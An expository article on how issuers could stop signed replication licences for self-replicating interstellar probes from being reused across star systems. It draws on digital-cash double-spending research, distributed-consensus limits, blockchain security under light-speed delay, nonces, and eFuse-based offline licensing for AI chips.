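# Preventing the Reuse of Replication Licences Between Star Systems Without a Shared Ledger

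## Replication licences and the double-spending problem

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that travels to another star, mines the asteroids and moons there, and builds working copies of itself, which travel on and do the same. Nobody has built one. A designer who wanted a thousand probes rather than a billion would need a way to stop construction in places that a radio message takes years to reach. One option is a replication licence, a digitally signed message that permits the building of one new probe or a stated number of them. The issuer, whose signing key makes a licence valid, would license only as many probes as it wanted. The holder is the probe that presents a licence in order to build a copy. Construction could start only after a verifier, which is part of a probe or local station, had checked and accepted the licence.

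Licences are vulnerable to reuse because they are data, which a probe can copy with almost no effort, and a copy of a valid licence is also valid. Designers of digital cash have faced the same problem, called double spending, since the 1980s. Their usual remedy depends on fast communication, which probes at different stars do not have.

### Why limit the number of probes

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of a self-reproducing machine in the 1940s. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, describes three units and an information tape. The building unit reads the tape as instructions and assembles the machine it describes. The copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the control unit coordinates the other two. If the tape describes the machine itself, the machine produces a second machine with its own tape. Because the copying unit does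 not interpret the tape, it copies anything else stored there, such as a licence, along with the design.

Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist, applied the idea to interstellar travel in 1980. As *More Recent Developments* recounts, Tipler argued that a single machine sent to another solar system would put that system's entire resources at its owner's disposal. The numbers then grow quickly. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, writes the population after m generations, with r offspring per probe in each generation, as

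N = (1 + r) + (1 + r)² + … + (1 + r)ᵐ

If each probe makes two copies per generation, 24 generations give 424 billion probes, enough to occupy the whole Galaxy in about a million years at a tenth of the speed of light. (This total counts surviving probes again in each later generation. Without the repeats there are 3²⁴ probes, or about 282 billion, which is still enough.) Tipler, following an earlier argument by Michael Hart, took the absence of such probes from the solar system as evidence that no other technological civilisation has arisen in the Galaxy.

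Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would never build these machines. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, describes their fear that a copying error might produce probes that attack their makers' home world, or that reproduce without limit and turn all the matter in the Galaxy into more probes. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, reports the argument's figure of about 10⁴⁷ probes within 150 generations, which is more a worst case than a forecast. The interstellar flight site Centauri Dreams notes that Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher replication rate than Tipler had.

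Wiley points out that Tipler had already answered this in his 1980 paper. Tipler conceded that mutation was a danger but argued that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight and can build in restrictions so deep that a mutated copy never works at all. Wiley adds a comparison with the human body, which goes through roughly 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime and often produces no malignant cancer. Exploring the Galaxy would take only about 100 billion replications, a hundred-thousandth as many. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because it assumes that a probe's factory would go wrong about as rarely per copy as a human cell does, and nobody has data on that. A cancer also dies with its patient, but a runaway probe could spread through the rest of the Galaxy.

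Even rare failures could fill much of the Universe with probes. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, models self-propagating technology that spreads between galaxies at a tenth of the speed of light, starting 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. In this model, half the Universe would be overrun by today if outbreaks had started in only about one per million galaxies. Hunting down surplus probes afterwards looks unpromising. Sagan and Newman suggested that some civilisations might build probes to prey on other probes, but Kipping cites later work by Duncan Forgan which found that predators do not, in general, reduce the population much. According to *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013), one reason is that predators struggle to catch probes that are always moving outwards when both have the same top speed.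 A limit on numbers therefore has to act before construction starts.

Error correction alone does not supply that limit, because a faithful copy of a probe with no limit also has no limit. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, expects advanced civilisations to favour slow, auditable replication because uncontrolled copying would be a major risk, and assumes that each successful probe produces only two or three more. Every probe would need a mechanism to enforce such a number. Ellery has proposed a counter that ends a lineage after a set number of generations, and concedes in an editorial, *The prospect of von Neumann probes*, that runaway replication calls for several layers of protection which nobody has yet explored. A licence would be one such layer.

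Manufacturing may impose its own limit. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026) notes that the classic NASA study of a self-replicating factory assumed the machine could make 90 to 96 percent of its own parts and would receive the rest from home. The missing parts, such as semiconductors and precision bearings, are the hardest to make. A probe that depends on a finite stock of imported chips can build only as many copies as the stock allows, and copying data does not add to the stock. Licences matter for probes that no longer need imported parts.

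### What a signature proves

A licence uses three cryptographic tools. The first is a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a digest, often 256 bits long. The same message always produces the same digest, and even a slight change produces a completely different one. If the hash function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same digest, so the digest can stand in for the message.

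A key pair is two mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. An outsider cannot feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

A digital signature combines the two. To sign a message m, the owner computes its digest H(m) and feeds that, along with the private key, into a signing procedure:

signature = Sign(private key, H(m))

Anyone with the public key can then run a second procedure, Verify(public key, m, signature), which returns yes or no. Cryptographers call the scheme unforgeable if an attacker who has seen valid signatures on any number of messages, even ones the attacker chose, cannot produce a valid signature on a message the owner never signed.

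A simple replication licence might look like this.

| Field | Sample content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Digest of the issuer's public key | Points the verifier to the right key |
| Licence number | 3 | Distinguishes this licence from the issuer's others |
| Permitted builds | 1 | Sets how many new probes the licence allows |
| Conditions | The new probe must match the design with digest 9C41… | Restricts what the holder may build |
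| Signature | Output of Sign on the digest of the four fields above | Ties the fields to the issuer |

The verifier reads the issuer field and finds the matching public key in its memory, where the issuer placed it before launch. It computes the digest of the first four fields and runs Verify. If Verify returns yes, the verifier checks that the proposed construction meets the conditions, and only then releases the machinery.

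Suppose a holder changes the number of permitted builds from 1 to 100. This changes the digest, so the old signature no longer matches and the verifier rejects the licence. Producing a matching signature would require the issuer's private key. The signature protects every other field in the same way, so a holder cannot swap in another design or invent licence number 4.

Now suppose the holder copies the licence unaltered, signature included. Verify receives the same public key, message and signature as before, so it returns the same answer. It will do so every time the licence is presented, because building a probe changes none of these inputs. Copying does not violate the definition of unforgeability either, since that rules out signatures on messages the issuer never signed, and the issuer signed this one.

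A signature establishes who issued a licence and that its contents are intact. No message signed in advance can show whether the licence has been spent, because that depends on what other holders and verifiers have done since the signing.

### Double spending and the ledger

Double spending means using one digital token more than once by presenting copies of it. This is possible because a buyer who sends a digital coin still has the file. Double spending is largely not a problem with paper money, because the buyer has to hand over the banknote.

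The standard defence against double-spending is a ledger, a record of spent tokens on which all verifiers agree. In early digital cash, a bank kept this record. When a shop received a coin, it sent the coin's number to the bank, which refused the sale if the number was already on the list and otherwise added it and approved the sale. Bitcoin replaces the bank with thousands of computers that keep copies of a common transaction history and follow rules for settling on a single version.

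Both arrangements have to check the ledger for a coin and record its sale as a single step. If two shops check the same coin at once, and both are told it is unspent before either sale is recorded, both sales go through. Software prevents this by ordering the requests and making the second wait for the first. The wait is a fraction of a second at a bank and commonly some minutes in Bitcoin. A replication ledger would work the same way with licence numbers instead of coin numbers, but a verifier at one star would wait years or centuries to hear from another.

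A private list is much easier to keep than a ledger. Any verifier can record the licences it has accepted. A ledger is a record that verifiers share, and a list at one star cannot include an entry that a verifier at another star made yesterday.

### Three ways to reuse a licence

A probe at star A has three licences in its memory, numbered 1, 2 and 3, each good for one build. Its onboard verifier keeps a private list of the licences it has accepted. The probe spends licences 1 and 2 on two offspring. When both are finished, it copies its memory into each of them, much as von Neumann's copying unit duplicates a tape, and sends one to star B and the other to star C. The copied memory includes the unspent licence 3 and the list, which shows only licences 1 and 2 as spent. All three machines now hold licence 3, although the issuer has authorised only one more probe.

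**Repeat use** is presenting a licence again to a verifier that has already accepted it. For example, the probe at A uses licence 3, then presents it to the same verifier again. The verifier's private list prevents this as long as the list survives. In a rollback attack, the holder restores the verifier's memory to a state from before the first use, which erases the record of that use.

**Parallel use** is presenting copies of a licence to different verifiers before any message could have travelled between them. For example, the probes at B and C might each present licence 3 to their local verifier in the same year. Each verifier finds no record of licence 3 in its list and approves it. Both verifiers have worked correctly, and better record-keeping at B would not help, because news of the licence's use at C could not yet have reached B.

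**Inherited use** is the use of an unspent licence by a new probe that received it when its parent's memory was copied. Licence 3 reached B and C this way. The term describes how a copy arrived, while parallel use describes where and when holders present it, so a single event can be both, as it is here. If the probe at A had sent licence 3 by radio to an unrelated probe and both had spent it, the use would be parallel but not inherited. If the probes at A and C are destroyed before they spend anything and the probe at B then spends licence 3, the use is inherited but not parallel, and it does not exceed the issuer's total.

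Inheritance deserves its own name because it needs no bad intent. Backing up a parent's memory into its offspring is sensible engineering, and it hands over the licences by default. It also compounds. Suppose that a probe holds n single-build licences, that it copies its memory into each offspring as soon as it has built it, and that every verifier's list passes down with the rest. After the first build, parent and offspring each hold the same n − 1 unspent licences. The total number of builds T(n) therefore satisfies

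T(n) = 1 + 2T(n − 1), with T(0) = 0

which gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three licences yield seven new probes, and ten yield 1,023. Forty yield about a trillion, more than Ellery's 24 generations produced. Every one of those builds passes an honest check against an accurate local list. (In the A-B-C example the total is five, because the parent waited until both offspring were complete before copying its memory.)

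The result is worse if each new verifier starts with an empty list. Every probe can then spend licence 3 once and pass it on to an offspring whose verifier has no record of it, so a single licence supports an endless lineage.

### Assumptions and sources of evidence

From here on, we make two assumptions. The first is that signatures cannot be forged, which requires the mathematics to stay sound and the issuer's private key to stay secret. That is a lot to assume over a mission of thousands of years. A large quantum computer would break the signature schemes most widely used today, though cryptographers have already designed replacements meant to withstand one.

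The second assumption is that verifiers run as designed, carrying out every check and releasing the machinery only when the checks succeed. The assumption does not cover holders, which may copy, hoard, transmit or replay licences as they please. It also does not guarantee that a verifier's memory is safe from rollback, since a verifier can follow its rules exactly while using a list that someone has restored to an earlier version.

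None of these schemes stops a machine built without a verifier, or its descendants, from replicating without a licence. A copying error that disables the verifier has the same effect as leaving it out, so licensing relies on Tipler's reply to Sagan and Newman in the older debate about mutation being broadly right. Ellery proposes redundant copies of the program, error-correcting codes and read-only storage to keep a probe's instructions intact over the generations, and a verifier would need at least that much protection.

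There appears to be no published protocol for licensing replication between stars that cannot consult a common ledger. The relevant results come from neighbouring fields. Digital cash research covers tokens that people spend while offline, and distributed computing has established what separated machines can agree on and how long agreement takes. Hardware security deals with devices that must keep secrets from their owners, and quantum cryptography offers tokens that the laws of physics prevent anyone from copying. None of this work addresses probes, and much of it assumes that a cheated party can eventually reach a bank or a court, which a verifier at star C cannot do.

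## Why star systems cannot agree in time on which licences are spent

Parallel use has a close counterpart in the theory of money. In *S-money*, Kent (2019) describes a bank that issues a token, only a random string of data with an agreed value. The bank has agents in many places, and an agent who accepts the string warns the others.

The warning cannot travel faster than light, so a customer with partners can copy the string and have them present it at spacelike separated points, which are so far apart in space and so close in time that no signal can pass between them. If two stars are 4.25 light-years apart, about the distance from the Sun to its nearest neighbour, this is true of any presentations made at the two stars less than 4.25 years apart. The bank discovers the fraud when its agents' reports arrive, but Kent points out that the goods may be gone by then and that a saboteur may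 not care about being discovered.

Under Kent's first remedy, cross-checking, an agent who receives the string pays only after confirming with all the others that none of them has accepted it. This takes about twice as long as a signal needs to cross the network, because a question has to go out and an answer has to come back. Kent considers the delay tolerable in some settings but not in fast global markets, and still less in interplanetary or interstellar ones. That objection may not hold for licences, though, because a probe that has spent a century in flight can wait longer than a currency trader.

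### What a verifier can know

Suppose verifiers at stars B and C, 4.25 light-years apart, are both entitled to accept licence 3. A holder presents it at B today, and the verifier there has to decide at once.

1. Consider two possible histories. In the first, nobody has ever presented licence 3 at C. In the second, the verifier at C accepted it a year ago.
2. In the second history, the news from C will not reach B for another 3.25 years. Until then the verifier at B has the same licence, the same private list and the same received messages in both histories.
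3. The verifier can base its decision only on what it has, so it decides the same way in both.
4. If it accepts, the second history ends with two probes built on a single-build licence. If it refuses, the first history ends with a holder that cannot use a valid licence.

Accepting licences at random does not solve this problem. If each of n verifiers independently accepts the licence with probability 1/n, the expected number of builds is one. But for large n, there is a 37 percent chance that no probe builds and a 26 percent chance that two or more do.

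The argument holds only if both verifiers are free to accept the licence. An issuer could remove the conflict by naming in advance the one star where the licence is valid, much as a customer using Kent's fixed-path tokens must declare where the token will next be valid.

Computer scientists know this dilemma as the CAP theorem, after consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 that no web service can guarantee all three, and Gilbert and Lynch proved it in 2002 in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. Consistency means the service behaves as if a single machine handled every request, one at a time. Availability means every request to a working machine eventually gets a response. Partition tolerance means both guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

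In the proof, the machines are split into two groups and every message between the groups is lost. A client writes a new value to one group, and later another client reads the value from the other. The second group has received the same messages as if nothing had been written, so it returns the old value, which is wrong. For licences, the write is C's entry recording that licence 3 is spent, and the read is B's search for such an entry.

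*Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, by Gilbert and Lynch, notes that in practice a message delayed for long enough may as well be lost, which is true for a verifier that must decide today. But the paper's definition of availability sets no deadline, so a verifier could wait for the message and still count as available. The original paper also covers waiting. If each machine has a timer and knows the longest time a message can take, it can query a central record, wait for a round trip plus processing time, and conclude that a message was lost if no reply has come. Such a service gives correct answers as long as every message gets through.

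If messages can be lost permanently, agreement is again impossible, even with timers. Distance alone therefore only makes a verifier wait. The verifier has to choose between refusing valid licences and risking reuse only when its deadline is shorter than the delay or a station never answers.

### How long a verifier has to wait

Golab (2018), in *Proving PACELC*, works out the cost of delay when no messages are lost. Suppose one machine writes a shared value while another reads it. If r is the time the read takes, w the time the write takes and d the shortest time a message needs to pass between them, then a consistent system must satisfy

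r + w ≥ d

If both operations finished sooner, no message from either could have affected the other, and the machines could not determine which came first. A system with timers and a constant delay d can meet this bound exactly. The writer broadcasts the new value and waits for d before completing the write, while readers consult their local copies instantly.

Accepting a licence takes both a read and a write, because the verifier must check that the licence is unspent and mark it as spent. Two competing verifiers each do both, which doubles the total. To see why, suppose each verifier broadcasts a claim to the licence, waits, and permits construction if no rival claim arrives during the wait. B waits w_B years and C waits w_C years. C broadcasts its claim t years after B, with t negative if C goes first.

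C's claim reaches B too late if t + d > w_B. B's claim reaches C too late if d > t + w_C. Both verifiers permit construction if both conditions hold, which happens when

w_B − d < t < d − w_C

A dishonest holder can find such a t whenever the left side is smaller than the right. To rule that out, the waits must satisfy

w_B + w_C ≥ 2d

The two stars can divide this total wait as they like. If they are 4.25 light-years apart, each verifier could wait 4.25 years. Alternatively, C could approve licences immediately while B waits 8.5 years, which amounts to keeping the ledger at C and requiring B to get C's permission.

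Under the equal division, a system that hears nothing assumes the licence is unspent. If C's transmitter fails just after C accepts the licence, B receives nothing, waits its 4.25 years and builds as well. B can prevent this by requiring an explicit reply from C, which is Kent's cross-check and takes a full round trip. Golab notes that practical storage systems rely on such acknowledgements, and that they at least double the minimum delay. With the cross-check, a failure at C stops B from building instead of allowing a second build.

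### What happens to a blockchain

Bitcoin seems a natural model for a replication ledger because it has no central office. Its computers, called miners, collect transactions into blocks, and each block contains the digest of the one before it. In a replication ledger, the blocks would list spent licences. Miners compete to add the next block by solving a puzzle that takes a huge number of guesses, so a miner's chance of winning is proportional to its computing power. If two miners extend the same block at about the same time, the chain forks. Miners work on the longest chain they have received, and the network eventually abandons the shorter branch along with any transactions found only there.

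An attacker can exploit the rule that a longer chain replaces a shorter one. The attacker spends a licence on the public chain while secretly building another chain that omits the transaction. Once a verifier has permitted construction, the attacker publishes the secret chain. If it is longer than the public chain, the record of the spent licence disappears and the attacker can use the licence again.

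Dembo, Tse and colleagues (2020), in *Everything is a Race and Nakamoto Always Wins*, give the condition under which this attack fails in the long run, for a network in which honest miners' messages take up to a time Δ to arrive:

β < (1 − β) / (1 + (1 − β)λΔ)

Here β is the attacker's share of all mining power and λ is the rate at which the whole network produces blocks, so λΔ is the number of blocks produced during one delay. Dembo and colleagues also argued that no other attack succeeds where this one fails, which makes the condition the exact limit of security. Blake, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous and Generalized Proof of Security of Bitcoin Protocol with Bounded Network Delay*, found that the proof wrongly treated the difference in length between the two chains as a random walk. They corrected the proof without changing the condition.

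The right-hand side accounts for wasted blocks. Honest miners produce (1 − β)λ blocks per unit of time. In the worst case, each block takes the full Δ to reach the other honest miners, and any blocks they find in the meantime compete with it instead of extending it. Each step in the honest chain therefore takes an average of 1/((1 − β)λ) to find a block plus Δ to deliver it. However fast the honest miners work, their chain cannot grow faster than one block per Δ, while an attacker with all its machines in one place does not have this limit.

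On Earth the effect is tiny. If blocks arrive every ten minutes and take ten seconds to spread, the condition still holds when an attacker has 49.8 percent of the mining power. When Δ is 4.25 years, the network produces about 223,500 blocks during each delay at the same rate, and almost all of the honest ones are wasted. The honest chain gains roughly one block every 4.25 years, so an attacker can outpace it with about 4.5 millionths of the total mining power.

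Slower blocks restore security. Solving the condition for the average time between blocks gives

1/λ > Δ × β(1 − β) / (1 − 2β)

| Attacker's share of mining power | Minimum block interval | For a delay of 4.25 years | For a delay of 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 Δ | 6 months | 11,000 years |
| 33% | 0.67 Δ | 2.8 years | 67,000 years |
| 45% | 2.5 Δ | 10.5 years | 250,000 years |
| 49% | 12.5 Δ | 53 years | 1.2 million years |

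The last column is for a network that spans the Galaxy. The wait is longer than even these intervals, because an attacker can win a short race by luck, so a careful verifier waits until several more blocks follow the one that records its licence. Six blocks, a common rule of thumb in Bitcoin, would take 63 years at an interval of 10.5 years.

The figure of 4.5 millionths is a worst case, since the formula assumes that every honest miner is a full Δ away from every other. Real miners would cluster around stars, and those at the same star would receive each other's blocks within hours. If most of the mining power were at one star, its chain would grow at close to full speed and an attacker would need far more than a few millionths. But miners at other stars would almost never get their blocks into the chain, so the miners at that one star would in effect control the ledger and everyone else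 would have to wait for their decisions. Unlike in Bitcoin, each successful fraud can also increase β, because a holder that reuses a licence gains a new probe, which can carry more mining computers.

### Proposals for money between planets

Ladha (2016), in *Hypothetical Problems concerning the Theory of Relativity on Cryptographic Currency Implementations*, models a cryptocurrency network as a set of points joined by light travel times, and argues that the block interval must grow with the longest route across it. For two planets orbiting the same star, Ladha's minimum interval is the average of their orbital radii in light travel time, which is half the greatest delay between them. By the condition of Dembo and colleagues, that minimum would tolerate an attacker with about 29 percent of the power in the worst case. Ladha concludes that a universal decentralised currency is infeasible and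 recommends separate currencies with exchange rates.

Bitcoin Wiki's *Bitcoin in the far future* estimates that miners on Mars with 20 percent of Bitcoin's mining power would see nearly all their blocks rejected, because Earth would usually have solved the same step already. For a currency that anyone in the Galaxy could mine, it guesses at a block interval of something like a million years, ten times as long as a signal takes to cross the Galaxy. With that interval, the currency could tolerate an attacker with almost 49 percent of the mining power.

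Puente and Puente (2025), in *Bitcoin as an Interplanetary Monetary Standard with Proof-of-Transit Timestamping*, set a stricter goal than security. They want miners on both planets to have a fair chance, with no more than 5 percent of blocks going to waste. A signal takes up to 44 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars and back, and their rough calculation divides this by 0.05 to get about 14.7 hours between blocks. For stars 4.25 light-years apart, the same calculation gives 170 years. Puente and Puente prefer to leave Bitcoin as it is on Earth and give Mars a local chain, whose coins people could exchange one for one with bitcoins. The company Unchained likewise imagines one blockchain for the solar system and others for more distant stars.

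In Charles Stross's novel *Neptune's Brood*, star systems share a common currency and accept the delay. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, two parties exchanging "slow money" need cryptographic verification from a third, and each transaction takes years because all three are in different star systems. A replication ledger could work in much the same way.

Separate currencies work for money because traders can set exchange rates between them. Exchange rates would not help an issuer cap the total number of probes. The equivalent for licences would be a separate stock for each star, and the cap would hold only if every verifier rejected licences from other stars' stocks.

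### Whether licences need full agreement

A blockchain puts every transaction into one agreed order, but preventing double spending does not require this. *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* (Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2019) proved this using a standard measure of how hard it is to coordinate machines. Consensus means getting several machines to agree on one of the values they have proposed. The consensus number of a type of shared object is the largest number of machines that can reach consensus using such objects and ordinary shared memory. A payment system in which every account has a single owner has consensus number 1, so machines can build such a system without solving consensus.

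The longer companion paper, *AT2* (Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2018), explains why with an example. If Alice pays Bob and Carol pays Drake, nobody needs to know which payment came first, because the payments involve different accounts. If Alice pays both Carol and Bob, the order could matter, since she may not have enough money for both. But only Alice can spend from her account, so she sets the order and everyone else just checks that she had the funds.

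A copied licence is more like an account with several owners. Guerraoui and colleagues proved that an account shared by k owners has consensus number k. Suppose three probes share an account containing 6 units and try to withdraw 5, 4 and 3 units respectively. Any two withdrawals add up to more than 6, so only one can succeed. The remaining balance is then 1, 2 or 3, which identifies the winner. Any system that reliably prevents overdrafts therefore also lets the three probes agree on a winner, so building it is at least as hard as achieving consensus among them.

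The probes at A, B and C that all hold licence 3 are in this position. The proof also shows that only the k owners need to agree, so the rest of the network does not have to take part. But an issuer may not know who those owners are, because a file can be copied without leaving a trace.

Even if each licence had only one owner, so that the verifiers did not have to choose between rival owners, they would still need messages from one another. The proof for single-owner accounts assumes a shared memory that every machine can read, which star systems do not have. For machines that communicate by messages, Guerraoui and colleagues replace the shared memory with a procedure called secure broadcast. The owner gives each payment the next number in sequence, signs it and broadcasts it. The procedure ensures that all correctly working machines receive the same payments from that owner in the same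 order. Each machine accepts a payment only if its number is the next one due and the account has enough money.

Secure broadcast is designed to stop a dishonest owner from sending one payment to B and a conflicting one with the same number to C. In typical versions, the recipients repeat what they have received to one another and accept a payment only after enough copies match. A verifier at B that relied on the owner's message alone would lose this protection. In a trial with up to 100 machines, the protocol processed 1.5 to 6 times as many payments as one based on consensus and cut delays by up to half. Even with a similar saving between stars, each remaining message would take years to arrive.

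### Consulting fewer verifiers

Cross-checking with every verifier becomes unwieldy in a large network. *Distributed Double Spending Prevention* (Hoepman, 2008) proposes dividing the bank's work among the network's members instead. Whoever receives a coin consults a group of other members, called a clerk set. In a single step, each clerk looks up its records of that coin and adds the new payment. If any two clerk sets share at least one honest clerk, that clerk will see both attempts to spend the same coin and the second will fail.

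The size of the sets depends on how the network chooses them. With n members, f of them dishonest, fixed sets need 2√(n(f + 1)) clerks each. Random sets can be much smaller, but they leave an attacker a slight chance of success. To keep that chance below 2⁻ˢ, each random set needs √(ns / ((1 − f/n) log₂ e)) clerks, where e is about 2.718. The table shows the results of Hoepman's formulas for a million members, a tenth of them dishonest, with s = 20, or about a one-in-a-million chance of fraud.

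| Choice of clerks | Clerks consulted per payment |
|---|---|
| Fixed sets | 632,000 |
| Random sets | 3,900 |
| Random sets that only have to stop 100 or more reuses of one coin | 390 |
| Sets determined by the coin's number, with up to 10 clerks corrupted on purpose | 17 |

The last method is so efficient because everyone who receives a given coin relies on the same small group. But an attacker can work out who the group's members are and whom to bribe.

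The third row reflects the more modest goal of limiting reuse. Hoepman reasons that spending a coin twice does little harm as long as nobody can spend it a hundred times, though this limit might be too weak for real money. It could suit licences rather well, because an issuer can allow for some reuse in advance. An issuer that wants at most 1,000 probes, and trusts the clerks to limit each licence to ten uses, can issue 100 licences.

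Clerk sets reduce the number of messages, but not the minimum delay. If B and C both consult the same clerk, the distances from B to the clerk and from the clerk to C must add up to at least d, the distance between B and C. Their two round trips therefore take at least 2d in total, which is the minimum found earlier for any pair of verifiers. A clerk halfway between them achieves this minimum, with each verifier waiting for d. Clerks scattered at random across the Galaxy would cause much longer waits, because some would be tens of thousands of light-years away. Hoepman also assumes that nobody joins or leaves the network while it is running, but self-replicating probes would break that assumption each time they built a new probe.

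Hoepman distinguishes all of this from a truly offline system, in which the recipient of a coin cannot check anything over a network and no tamper-proof device forces the spender to follow the rules. Hoepman considers the chances of preventing double spending in such a system slim. A verifier that permits construction as soon as a probe arrives, without consulting anyone, is offline in this sense even if it has a good radio.

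### When waiting is affordable

Verifiers at several stars cannot accept any valid licence immediately and also rule out reuse. If they can wait, they can rule it out, and the question becomes how long that takes. Gilbert and Lynch report that when every message arrives within a known time, machines can reach consensus in f + 1 rounds of messages even if up to f of them crash. A network that tolerates ten crashed stations would therefore need 11 rounds to settle a dispute, which is about 47 years if each round takes 4.25 years and 1.1 million years if each takes 100,000.

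Travel between stars is slow enough to make the shorter of these waits seem reasonable. A probe that covers 10 light-years at a tenth of the speed of light spends 100 years in flight. Sending a query back to the star it came from and receiving the answer takes 20 years, so checking after arrival adds a fifth to the time for each hop. The proportion is the same for any distance at that speed. A parent could even start the check when it launches its offspring, so that the answer could be waiting at the destination. But the licence would then be spent before the voyage had succeeded, and if the probe were lost on the way, the licence would be lost too.

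Checking with neighbours is enough only if every copy of the licence is nearby. A radio signal travels ten times as fast as the probe, so a holder can send copies far beyond the next star. Unless something confines the licence to a region, the verifier has to consult the whole network. For the same 10-light-year hop, the check takes as long as the voyage once the network is 50 light-years across. A region of that size around the Sun would contain roughly 200 stars. Across the Galaxy, the check takes 200,000 years, or 2,000 times as long as the voyage. If each of Ellery's 24 generations waited for a full galactic check, the waits would add 4.8 million years to an expansion that otherwise takes about one million.

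An issuer who wants to limit replication might accept even that delay. Reliability is a bigger obstacle. If every verifier has to reply, one failed station stops construction everywhere, and in 200,000 years some stations will almost certainly fail. If the others carry on without a silent station, a holder can spend a licence there while its transmitter is broken and then spend it again elsewhere. Requiring replies from only a majority of stations would cope with scattered failures, but in a galactic network the majority would still be spread over tens of thousands of light-years.

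A regional ledger looks more practical. Stars in a cluster 20 light-years across could check every licence with one another in at most 40 years, if their verifiers refuse licences issued for other clusters.

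## Nonces, serial numbers and expiry dates

The simplest defences against reuse need no messages between verifiers and rely on a nonce, a number that a verifier should accept only once. CSF Tools' *Replay-Resistant Authentication*, which reproduces a US government security standard, lists nonces and challenges among the ways to stop an attacker from resending a recorded valid message. Either the issuer or the verifier can supply the nonce.

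If the nonce comes from the issuer, it is a serial number, like the licence numbers that each verifier in the A-B-C example records in its private list. The issuer can sign every licence before launch and never needs to hear from the probes again.

A nonce chosen by the verifier is called a challenge. The verifier generates a fresh random number, the holder sends it to the issuer, and the issuer signs a licence that includes it. The verifier accepts the licence only if it contains the current challenge, then deletes the challenge so that the licence can't be used again. The verifier needs no list of used nonces, but every build has to wait for a message to travel to the issuer and back.

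### What a list of used numbers prevents

Large websites face a small version of the A-B-C problem. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, lets a returning visitor's browser use a ticket from an earlier visit to send data in its first message. An eavesdropper can record that message and send it again. The TLS 1.3 standard, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), requires each server to accept such a message at most once, for example by recording recent messages and rejecting repeats. If the servers do not share their records, an attacker can still replay the message once at each server.

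A verifier's private list likewise guarantees at most one use per verifier, so the probes at B and C could each use their inherited copy of licence 3. A website's fixed number of servers limits reuse, but each reuse of a replication licence produces another probe with its own verifier, so the number of possible reuses grows each time.

The standard also covers servers that have just started and whose records are empty. Such a server should refuse these first messages until any that an attacker could have used before the start are too old to pass, which takes around ten seconds on the Internet. The equivalent rule for a probe would be to refuse every licence signed before its verifier was first switched on. That would prevent inherited use, because an inherited licence is always signed before then. But a new probe could then build nothing until a newly signed licence arrived from the issuer,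 and a holder could also copy that licence to other new probes.

### Petrie's licences for AI chips

The most detailed published design for numbered licences is for AI chips, the processors that companies use to train AI models. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a system called offline licensing, in which a chip stops working if its owner stops supplying licences from a regulator. This would make smuggled or stolen chips useless. The chip checks each licence itself. Petrie aimed for a version that manufacturers could add to existing chips by updating the firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip.

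Each licence states how many clock cycles the chip may run, which chip the licence is for, and the licence's own ID number. The regulator signs all three. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about six days at two billion cycles per second. The chip follows these steps when it starts up and whenever its allowance runs out:

1. It looks in its permanent memory for a licence that passes four checks. The device ID must match the chip's own, the licence ID must be larger than the largest one already used, the allowance must be reasonable (not negative, for instance), and the signature must match the regulator's public key.
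2. If no licence passes, the chip refuses to compute and requests one.
3. If a licence passes, the chip records the licence ID and then adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. The chip subtracts cycles as it runs. At zero it halts and returns to step 1.

Storing only the largest accepted ID takes less memory than storing a list, but the licences have to be used in order, since a chip that accepts licence 3 first can never use licences 1 and 2. The rule also has the same weakness as a list. After two builds, the record at A is 2. The parent copies that record to B and C, so chips at all three stars will accept licence 3, because 3 is larger than 2.

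The device-ID check is much stronger. If licence 3 names the verifier at A, the verifiers at B and C refuse it whatever their records show, which prevents both parallel and inherited use. This works only if every verifier has a unique ID that nobody can change, and if the issuer knows that ID before signing. Petrie's regulator licenses chips that already exist, but an issuer signing before launch would be licensing probes that nobody has built yet. How those probes would get their IDs depends on the hardware.

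The chip also needs somewhere safe to record the largest ID. An owner can usually rewrite ordinary flash memory, and signing the record does not help much, because the owner can restore an old record along with its valid signature. Petrie suggests using spare eFuses, which are links that a chip can burn out but never restore. Chips already use eFuses to block outdated firmware, and perhaps tens or hundreds are left over. Recording each licence burns at least one new fuse, so a chip with 100 spare fuses can use at most 100 licences in its lifetime. Petrie therefore suggests making each licence larger, so that fewer are needed. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, likewise consider burning one fuse per step practical only for small counts that rarely change, such as the number of licences activated.

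A probe that will build two or three copies needs only two or three fuses. But copying a probe's memory does not burn any fuses in the offspring. A new verifier starts with all its fuses intact and its record at zero, so without the device-ID check, B and C would accept licences 1 and 2 again as well as licence 3. To prevent this, the parent would have to burn its offspring's fuses to match its own before switching the offspring on.

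### Marking first and copying second

Petrie's chip records a licence before it credits the allowance, and a verifier should likewise mark a licence as spent before it releases the machinery. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker could time a power cut to stop the chip's memory from updating properly. A badly timed power cut wastes a licence if the verifier marks it first, but can leave a finished probe and an unspent licence if the verifier releases the machinery first. The order matters more for probes than for Petrie's chips, which lose any remaining allowance when the power goes off.

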